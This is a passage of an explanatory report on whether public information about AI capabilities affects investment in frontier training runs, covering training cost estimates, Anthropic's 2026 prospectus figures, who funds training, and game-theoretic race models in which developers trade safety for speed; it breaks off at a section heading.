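# Whether public information about AI capabilities changes investment in frontier training

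## How capability information could change who pays for training

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build each of their most advanced AI models in a training run, which uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database, put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars in September 2025, with spending growing 2.4-fold a year. Much of the money comes from cloud companies, chip makers, venture funds, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and, since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the stock market.

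Funders of frontier training have to guess what the next model will be able to do, partly from what current models can do. A striking demonstration might therefore persuade them to invest money they would otherwise have withheld. People who measure AI systems for safety reasons have worried about this. Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, accepted that the measurement work she was about to fund at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy "might demonstrate possible commercial use cases and spark more investment". But publishing results may have little effect on investment, because the companies that can afford the largest runs often work closely with the laboratories and may already know the results.

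### Terms

A frontier training run is the training of a model that is among the most capable in the world on the day its training ends. Other definitions use the amount of computation instead of ability. California law, in the text that CounselStack reproduces, sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, while Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute at its release. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses the advantages and disadvantages of using technical inputs and capability metrics in legal definitions. Ability is the better measure for a question about investment because it is what investors hope to buy. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 operations in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had found more than 30. The drawback of defining the frontier by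 ability is that nobody can be sure a run qualifies until it ends, so investors have to fund it without knowing whether it will.

Public capability information is any publicly available material that shows what AI systems can do, including releases, demonstrations, papers, benchmark scores, evaluation reports and prospectuses. Private capability information is what a laboratory's staff, partners or chosen investors learn but the laboratory has not published. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, became public on 26 October 2026. Some investors had already heard some of its financial information at a company event, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*.

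Information that AI companies share privately with investors sometimes becomes public. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and one source passed this to Reuters in October 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Revenue is evidence that customers find a model's capabilities worth paying for, though it doesn't measure those capabilities directly. Investors probably follow it more closely than benchmark scores.

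A marginal funder is an investor undecided enough that new information could change whether, or how much, it pays. Some investors told reporters that they might wait for the first enthusiasm over Anthropic's shares to fade before buying, and they were probably marginal funders. A company that has already put billions into a laboratory and supplies its computers is probably not a marginal funder.

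### More investment, a bigger run or an earlier one

Claims that news "increased AI investment" can refer to different things. Total AI investment includes data centres, chips, shares in laboratories and shares in small software firms. The budget of the next frontier run is a fraction of that total, and the two are only weakly related.

News that a laboratory has raised another $10 billion reveals very little about the size of its next training run, as Anthropic's accounts show. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and on 30 June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash, equal to 80% of everything raised, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that at least $5.93 billion of this went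 to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The budget of a single run can't be worked out from that estimate, because Anthropic treats its computers as one pool and does not disclose how it divides them.

Capability information could also change when a company pays for training. Suppose a company would have spent $10 billion on a training run in 2028 but, after news about AI capabilities, spends it in 2027. Its total investment over the two years is the same, but a frontier model arrives a year sooner, which counts as an effect for anyone concerned with the pace of AI development.

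Spending also responds to news with a lag. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so an investor who changes their mind today mostly affects chips that will arrive in a year or more. The company can move existing chips from serving customers to training much sooner, but it loses sales by doing so. Existing commitments also slow the response to bad news. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK) cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the capacity.

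### The channels

Information could reach a funder's decision in at least six ways:

- It corrects an underestimate. A fund manager who thought that models could only draft emails watches one finish a week's programming.
- It shows that a method works. A laboratory publishes a training technique, and the next one to try it takes less of a gamble.
- It reveals a rival's lead. Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model to keep pace with OpenAI after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, in Saini and Wang's account.
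- It reveals that costs are lower or higher than funders thought. From Anthropic's prospectus, Tom's Hardware estimated that five of its computing contracts would cost $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annual revenue at the pace of mid-2026.
- It proves customer demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, as Khaleej Times reported in *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).
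- It reveals danger and deters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company would not list its shares that year, and cited AI safety.

Of these kinds of information, evidence of danger is the hardest to classify as raising or lowering investment. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a line that Nolan (2026) singled out from the usual warnings in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. About three weeks later, the company sold some 19% more shares than it had planned, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. The sale does not show that danger attracts investors, or even that they are indifferent to it, because the warning was hardly new. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety concerns, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant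 Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts, and any prospectus lists risks. Evidence of an alarming capability can also be evidence of a useful one, since a model that can break into a bank's network is also very good at programming.

### A threshold rule

The simplest way to model the decision is to compare the expected payoff with the cost. Let p be the probability that the run succeeds, V the payoff if it does, and C the cost. The investor should fund the run if

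p × V > C, or equivalently p > C / V.

If a training run costs $10 billion and would pay off $100 billion, it is worth funding only if its chance of success is above 10%. An outsider that puts the chance at 5% expects to get back $5 billion, so it declines. If news raises its estimate to 15%, it expects $15 billion and funds the run. An insider that already puts the chance at 30% would fund the run with or without the news.

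To raise an outsider's estimate that the run will succeed from 5% to 15%, news must move the odds from 1:19 to 3:17. By Bayes' rule, it must therefore be about 3.4 times as likely if the run will succeed as if it will fail, a fairly modest requirement that a good demonstration could meet. If the same news is also new to the insider, it raises the insider's estimate from 30% to about 59%. That is a bigger jump in percentage points than the outsider's, but the insider's yes-or-no choice stays the same. News changes a funder's choice only if it moves their estimate across the threshold, however large the change in the estimate.

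The channels affect different terms in the rule. Correcting an underestimate or proving that a method works raises p. Proof of demand raises V. If the payoff turns out to be $250 billion, the threshold drops to 4% and the outsider at 5% pays without having changed its mind about the technology. News about costs changes C, which can affect insiders' decisions too. If the run cost $40 billion, the threshold at the original payoff would be 40% and the confident insider at 30% would not pay.

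### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest omission is rivals. It assumes that staying out costs nothing, which may be false for an established company. Suppose staying out would lose such a company $6 billion of existing business, and taking part would save that business even if the new model disappointed. The net cost of the run is then $4 billion and the threshold is 4%, so news of a rival's progress could lead the company to invest. But a rival's lead can also shrink the prize. If a latecomer can hope for only $40 billion, the threshold rises to 25%, and an investor who sees a 15% chance of success stays out. Researchers can use race games, which are models where each side's effort depends on its beliefs about the other, to work out when one effect outweighs the other.

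Competitors also affect when to invest. An investor who sees a 15% chance of success expects a net gain of $5 billion from paying now. Suppose it could instead wait a year, learn for certain whether the approach works, and pay only if it does. Its expected gain would be 15% of $90 billion, or $13.5 billion, so it should wait unless the delay would cut the prize below about $43 billion. Good news may therefore not be enough to make an investor hurry unless it has close competitors, in which case even quite weak news might be.

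Chips are also limited. Anthropic says that it has consistently had more customer demand than computing power to meet it. When suppliers have already sold their output for the next year, a newly enthusiastic investor can outbid another buyer or push up the price, but can't increase the supply of chips in the short run. The extra money therefore changes who trains the next model before it changes how much training is done overall, although high prices should eventually lead manufacturers to build more factories.

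Finally, laboratories and cloud companies usually adjust their budgets by degrees, rather than choosing between $10 billion and nothing. Suppose a company picks a budget x, in billions of dollars, to maximise 2θ√x − x, where θ stands for its optimism and the square root reflects diminishing returns. The best budget is x = θ², so a company whose best budget is $10 billion will raise it by 21%, to $12.1 billion, if it becomes 10% more optimistic. The insider in the worked example "does not move" only because the rule allows just two options. If it could choose any budget, an insider who learned something new could add billions without coming near a threshold, although one who had already seen the results in private would have nothing new to respond to.

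### Why a small number of funders cuts both ways

Anthropic (2026) reported at the close of its public offering that seven companies had bought $26.0 billion of stock alongside it: Advanced Micro Devices, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. These companies make or rent out the hardware that AI companies run on. They received non-voting shares, a class held primarily by "strategic business partners", according to the prospectus. Such companies probably don't wait for a benchmark score to find out how a laboratory is doing, since some of them can see its orders for next year's chips.

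If most of the money comes from funders like these, public information should have little effect on investment, because the people who decide already know it. These funders may also be less sensitive to the odds of success. A chip maker that invests $10 billion in a laboratory and earns $4 billion in profit on the chips the laboratory buys has a net cost of $6 billion. With the worked example's figures, it should accept a 6% chance of success, while a pension fund needs 10%.

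On the other hand, the seven companies paid about $3.7 billion each on average. A single company could therefore decide to pay for a large part of a run, whereas one investor's change of mind barely affects the total in a market with thousands of small investors. A persuasive demonstration to one hesitant chief executive might affect funding more than a year of newspaper coverage.

The listing has also made public information more important. Anthropic received roughly $117.6 billion before fees, 78% of it through the public offering and 22% from the partners. Some buyers in the public offering had attended private briefings, but many must have relied on the prospectus and the press.

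### What would count as evidence

Public information can have influenced an investment only if the funder made its decision after the information came out. The relevant date is when the funder committed itself, which may be months before the investment was announced. The date on which the funder learned the news matters just as much. If an investor saw a system in private in March and the laboratory showed it publicly in June, an investment in July is not evidence of the effect of publication.

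Timing is weak evidence by itself, as the weeks before Anthropic's listing show. In early October 2026 prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion, The Paypers reported, and after a briefing on its finances later that month they lowered their valuation to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion. The briefing may have caused this drop, but shares around the world were also falling at the time. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology-heavy companies, lost 6.4%, and the valuations under discussion fell to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion. Anyone who compared only the first and last figures would have attributed to the briefing some of the decline that the falling market caused.

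Event studies try to remove this kind of noise by comparing how a share moved in a short window around the news with how it would have been expected to move given the rest of the market. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied the method to disclosures of what AI agents can do, and called the application "intentionally exploratory". Even a clean result would show only how shareholders priced the news. A cloud company's management sets its training budget, and can react to the same news in the opposite direction.

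Documents about the decision-makers' motives help close that gap. The best are emails, board papers and internal forecasts written before the decision by people who did not expect the public to read them. Press releases and interviews are less reliable, because laboratories tend to want to credit their results for their fundraising and investors tend to want to appear far-sighted.

The hardest part is establishing credibly what would have happened without the information. A budget the company approved before the news can help show this, as can the behavior of a similar funder that did not get the news or already knew it. If another investor was ready to buy the same shares, the information may have changed who paid for the training without changing the amount.

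## What a frontier training run costs and who can pay for it

The cost C in the threshold rule can mean several sums. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives three estimates for GPT-4. The final training run cost $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Counted the same way, hardware for the model's whole development, including experiments, cost $90 million. Buying the machines outright cost $800 million.

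The relevant figure depends on who is paying. A company that already owns a data centre risks roughly the $40 million, because if the model disappoints, it still has the chips and can rent them out or use them to train another model. An investor in a laboratory also pays for the experiments. A newcomer needs either the $800 million or a cloud company willing to rent it the machines.

The cost of experiments is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, with a median of 2.2, but they had data on only a few cases. Meta reported that the total cost of OPT-175B, its imitation of GPT-3, was roughly twice that of the largest run. About 63% of the computing for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, was used on smaller versions. The low costs that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has reported were for final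 runs, so the comparable figure for GPT-4 is $40 million, not $90 million.

Capital expenditure is an even less direct measure of training cost, because data centres last for years and serve customers as well as researchers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, but another company's data centres could mostly serve customers.

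### How to estimate the cost of one model

The method that Cottier and colleagues prefer charges a training run for the share of the hardware's value that it uses up. They call this the amortised cost:

amortised cost = value per chip when training starts × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the annual rate at which a chip loses value as better ones appear. BLOOM is a good example because its developers published the number of chip-hours it used, which was 1,161,261 on Nvidia's A100 chip.

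1. **Price the hardware.** An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.66 and the network between servers by another 1.23, which makes about $30,600 per chip.
2. **Subtract the value already lost.** If training began 1.6 years after the chips became available, each was by then worth about $18,300.
3. **Charge for the use.** The chip-hours equal 132.6 years of work by a single chip. Multiplying 132.6 by $18,300 and by 0.32 gives about $780,000.
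4. **Add electricity.** Suppose that each chip, with its share of the server, has a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts and draws 75% of that on average, and that cooling and power distribution add a quarter. The run then used about 870,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $70,000 at 8 cents each.

The total is about $850,000. The 1.6 years, 0.8 kilowatts and 8 cents are round assumptions, but the result is close to the $0.8 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for BLOOM. They also used a simpler method, multiplying the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company, and got $1.99 million, or about $1.71 per chip-hour.

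BLOOM's budget is a check on both figures. The project had a grant of about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, so the run probably cost about $1.2 million. This is between the two estimates and somewhat nearer the amortised one.

To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named on each model's paper and guessed how much of their time the model took (a median of 20%) and what they earned (a median of $330,000 a year, including shares). At those medians, GPT-4's 284 contributors would have cost about $19 million for each year of development. Across the four models they studied this way, staff made up 29–49% of the total cost of development and energy only 2–6%.

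### Published estimates and their growth

Stanford University's annual AI Index report estimates training costs using cloud rental rates. It put the final runs at about $79 million for GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The GPT-4 figure is twice the amortised estimate, the usual gap between the two methods. The Gemini Ultra figure is more than six times the amortised estimate of $30 million.

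Most of that difference probably comes from Google's chips, called TPUs, which it designs itself and doesn't sell. Cottier and colleagues therefore had to guess what one costs the company. They estimated about $5,200 for the TPU v4, between a manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 price of an equivalent Nvidia chip. Estimates based on TPU costs could be wrong by a factor of five. But if the guess is roughly right, Google could train Gemini Ultra for a fraction of what a customer would have paid to rent the same machines. Its C in the threshold rule would then have been several times lower, so it could accept much worse odds.

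The growth rate of training costs, 2.4-fold a year, is more certain than the cost of any single run. Cottier and colleagues estimated it from amortised costs since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and the rental method gave 2.5. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's in March 2023, a frontier run will cost about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, with a range of $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion using the ends of the interval. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure above this trend when he said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

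No reliable public estimate exists of what it cost to train the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both estimation methods require the number of chip-hours, or the amount of computation to infer it from, and the developers disclose neither.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's prospectus gives a laboratory's whole computing bill, which at least limits what one run could have cost.

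| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $0.4 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $9.9 billion |

The figures for 2025 come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and those for 2024 follow from the growth it reported. The computing bill for July to September is the nine-month total of $18.8 billion, from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, minus the half-year figure.

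Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If all of that minimum had gone to a single model, and the final run had made up the share of development that was typical in 2020–22, the run would have cost between $1.5 billion and $4.9 billion. Each run probably cost less, because Anthropic worked on several models in 2026 and its staff use Claude heavily. A range from several hundred million dollars to a few billion fits both the accounts and the historical trend, and public information doesn't narrow it much further.

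The bill can also grow without any increase in training. Between July and September, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, about half of the quarter's total. This capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Part of the increase in spending therefore came from higher prices.

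Anthropic has committed to spend much more than it has spent so far. In early November it put its signed contracts at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and the total soon reached $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A further $150–175 billion of agreements had no fixed dollar amount. CNN Chile reported that $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. In the twelve months from October 2026, $69.8 billion is due, nearly twice the annual rate of the company's computing spending in the third quarter.

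Some of this spending can be cancelled early. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Tom's Hardware noted that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic has no such exit from its $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip maker Broadcom. If disappointing results led Anthropic to cut its spending, it would probably cut the SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, first.

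### Where the money comes from

**Cloud companies** have the most money to spend. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can pay for data centres from the profits of their existing businesses, and can sell bonds when those profits fall short. Alphabet's Google trains frontier models itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explained that Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

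Laboratories pay for training with money from share sales and, increasingly, from revenue. Mint reported that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and CNN Chile reported $131.9 billion at the end of September. The total Anthropic had raised from investors did not change in between, so its customers must have covered roughly all of its running costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion.

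The share sale in November brought Anthropic's reserves to about $250 billion, more than half of what its contracts require before the end of 2030. The company could pay for a training run of several billion dollars without asking any investor. New information would therefore affect spending on its next model mainly by changing the minds of its own managers, who see the results before anyone else. Outside investors matter more for later models, because the contracts require $105 billion a year, which is more than the company earns. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts.

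**Chip suppliers** invest in their own customers. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares that Anthropic sold to business partners at its listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips. Anyone who adds up Nvidia's investment, Anthropic's cloud contract and Microsoft's capital spending could therefore count some of the same dollars three times.

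**Lenders** finance the hardware. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that pieces together the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, describes a company that bought Google's chips to lease them to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If that is right, most of the lenders' money depends on Broadcom's ability to pay, so the lenders have little reason to follow what Claude can do. The newsletter also mentions a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

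Sovereign wealth funds and other state-backed investors, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX, can pay from oil income and accumulated savings, and governments can pay from taxes and borrowing. Cottier and colleagues expected that only a few large companies and government institutions could afford to keep training frontier models.

### Why cost keeps the number of funders small

A model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a company with many customers can spread the cost and a newcomer can't. Renting lowers the barrier, since a developer doesn't have to spend $800 million on hardware to do $40 million of training, but cloud companies give their best prices to customers who commit for years. The computing that Anthropic rented at short notice helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. A newcomer without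 long contracts would pay short-notice prices for all its computing, and might not be able to get the chips.

Electricity is another obstacle. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the computers used to train Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts, and that power demand was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, the largest training run would need a gigawatt in 2028. The ten largest power plants in the United States can each produce 3 to 7 gigawatts. Gigawatt sites take years to arrange, so an investor who decides today that AI is worth billions will find that others have already reserved much of the power.

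Companies also have to pay for a new training run with each generation of models. If a company trains one frontier model a year and each costs 2.4 times as much as the last, all its earlier runs together cost only about 71% as much as the next one. Some companies that could afford the last model will therefore be unable or unwilling to pay for the next. Even a committed funder has to decide again each time, so new information can regularly affect the decision.

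### Cheaper to copy, dearer to lead

While the cost of leading rises, the cost of catching up with any given model falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described both trends in one simple model. An investment of i dollars buys some number of operations, f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. Algorithms turn those operations into performance, p:

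p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, it costs less to train a model to a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given investment produces a better model, which they call the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is the access effect. Spending $1,000 in 2021 could have produced a much better classifier, which is the performance effect.

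By some estimates, the computing available per dollar doubles about every two years, and better algorithms halve the computing a language model needs every 10 to 25 months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given level of performance every 7 to 12 months. After three years, a company could match a $1 billion model for roughly $30–130 million. If the leading companies' spending per run grew 2.4-fold a year from $1 billion, it would reach about $14 billion in the same period.

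The access effect therefore helps more organisations match past frontier models but does little to increase the number that can train the next one. An impressive demonstration may persuade dozens of companies and governments that they need a similar model. By the time they have raised the money and trained it, their model is unlikely to be among the most capable in the world, so their spending adds to AI investment but probably not to investment in frontier training.

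In the model, everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms. In practice, the leaders keep some of their methods secret, which widens their advantage. But a developer that releases its AI model's parameters lets others skip the cost of training.

Leading may not always be worth the price. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on many tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody would pay much for a better one. If most of the work that customers want from AI is like this, cheap imitators will catch up and the payoff from the next frontier run will shrink. But where AI systems compete directly with each other, as in financial trading or lawsuits, even a slightly better model can take most of the reward. Investors who keep paying for frontier runs are in effect betting that enough valuable work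 has no ceiling, or that the ceiling is still far away. If reports show that a new model is only a little better than its predecessor at the tasks customers pay for, investors have reason to doubt that the next one will earn back its cost.

### How many organisations will be at the frontier?

The two effects also show up in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects how many notable models developers will train at different scales. The first model above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. If existing trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Someone who defined the frontier by that threshold would conclude that a great many organisations will soon be able to pay for frontier training.

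The picture changes if the comparison is with the largest run of the year. Epoch AI also projected how many models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the computing of the largest, and what the machines for that largest run will cost to buy:

| Scenario for 2030 | Models within a tenth of the largest run | Hardware for the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3 | $30 billion |
| Median | 11 | $200 billion |
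| Aggressive | 56 | $1 trillion |

These are counts of models, and one developer can train several. In the conservative scenario, one or two developers pay for the three models. At the same ratio, the median scenario would have four to seven developers, each with access to at least $20 billion of hardware, assuming it trained for as long as the leader.

The 56 models in the aggressive scenario would not mean 56 funders, though the scenario looks like an exception. A training run a tenth the size of the largest would need about $100 billion of hardware. Even if each set of machines trained four models in a year, training all 56 would take 14 sets, costing at least $1.4 trillion. Epoch AI had already reduced the spending in its median and aggressive scenarios because it implied unreasonably high electricity use in 2030.

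The projections date from May 2025 and extrapolate a weak trend. The historical median is three models a year near the top, but the count has varied a good deal. The projections also leave out models that developers never reveal. Still, the most plausible reading is that a handful of developers train frontier models. The number of independent funders may be smaller, since Google trains its own models and also pays for some of Anthropic's.

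## Models in which spending responds to information

The threshold rule deals with one funder at a time. Game theorists have modelled races between rivals who learn about each other's progress, but these models leave out money. Forecasters have modelled how spending on training might grow without including rivals. There is still no complete model of how capability news affects frontier training.

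### A race between two laboratories

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

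A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, the result depends on what they know:

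- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + e). Weaker teams therefore take more risks.
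- If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses s. The laggard can overtake by dropping just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, or it can let the leader win and get (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

In each case safety can't go above 1.

If two laboratories have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.70. The stronger one wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. But if the weaker laboratory's capability were 0.4, it couldn't catch up even by abandoning all precautions. A leader that knew this could be completely safe, and the risk would fall from 25% to zero.

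Whether publication is dangerous on average depends on how often races are close and how hostile the rivals are. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Neither capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues emphasised that information can increase the danger, but noted the exception in the second row. When enmity is low and capability matters much less than cutting corners, teams that can't see each other take more risks than teams that can.

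The number of teams matters at least as much as whether capabilities are public. With e = 1 and µ = 2, publishing capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42% when there are two teams, and adding a third team raises it further, to 53%. The game can't be used to predict whether publication would attract a third team, because the number of teams is fixed from the start.

### When a lead doesn't guarantee victory

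In that game, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this assumption with a formula that allows for luck. If k is a competitor's performance, x − s, then

P(1 wins) = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The parameter m, the race's decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance whatever its lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m approaches infinity, the game becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

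Suppose two laboratories are equally capable and both know it, and let e = 1. Cutting safety, s, by ε raises a laboratory's chance of winning by ε × m/4, and a win is worth s. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races that the laboratory wins. The two effects balance at s = 2/m. If m is 2 or less, both laboratories take every precaution. The chance of disaster is 50% at m = 4 and 80% at m = 10. Safety falls to zero only as m approaches infinity.

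Emery-Xu and colleagues also calculated the average risk across all capabilities for one set of values (enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44). Keeping capabilities private was more dangerous than publishing them when m was below 6, and safer when m was above 6. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close rivals, who quickly become more careful as luck matters more because cutting corners gains them less. When capabilities are private, most of it comes from weak competitors who suspect they are behind, and they change their behaviour more slowly.

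Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works. Training a larger version of a working model seems closer to the first case, since developers can predict much of the improvement that extra computing will bring. Inventing a new training method is closer to the second.

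In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capability results and still invested in safety, which is hard to explain if the race is highly decisive. This is weaker evidence now that developers keep secret how much computing they use. Benchmark scores also measure only part of what a laboratory can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues advised readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

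### Adding money to the race

In both games, a laboratory has fixed resources and chooses only how much speed to give up for safety, not how much to spend. Publication could therefore make laboratories in these games more reckless without increasing spending on training. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested an extension in which states choose their spending, and noted that the best choice might then be to stay out of the race.

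In economic models of contests, players choose how much to spend. In a standard model that goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of $100 billion. If they are equally efficient, each spends $25 billion. If one needs four times as much money for the same progress, and both know it, each spends $16 billion and the more efficient one wins 80% of the time. News that a race is close should therefore raise spending, and news that one side is far ahead should lower it, even for the leader.

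The model above assumes that both laboratories know the prize exists. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), by Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir, instead studies research contests in which participants are unsure whether the project is feasible. News of a competitor's partial success then encourages them, because the goal may be within reach, but also discourages them, because the competitor is ahead.

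Suppose a laboratory thinks a new method has a 20% chance of working and that, if the method works, the laboratory has a 50% chance of beating its rival to a $100 billion prize. Its expected prize is $10 billion. The rival then announces that it has done half the work. If the laboratory now thinks the method has a 60% chance of working, but that its own chance of winning if it does is only 30%, its expected prize rises to $18 billion. If the laboratory had already been certain that the method worked, the same announcement would have cut its expected prize from $50 billion to $30 billion.

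Disclosure should therefore increase spending most when people doubt that a technology will work, and it may reduce spending once they are confident. A contest organiser can use this effect by choosing when to reveal progress. Nobody has that control over frontier AI, where each laboratory decides what to publish and has its own reasons to attract or discourage competitors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races in which governments did change their budgets. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the United States greatly increased its funding, to 0.4% of GDP by 1944. This fits the idea that governments invest more when evidence shows a technology is feasible, but the United States had also entered the war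 in December 1941, which would have raised military spending anyway.

The missile race of the 1950s is an example of false information about a rival. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Most of the American build-up came after this correction, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The false estimate may have started the programme, but it can't explain its eventual size.

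### Cotra's spending trend

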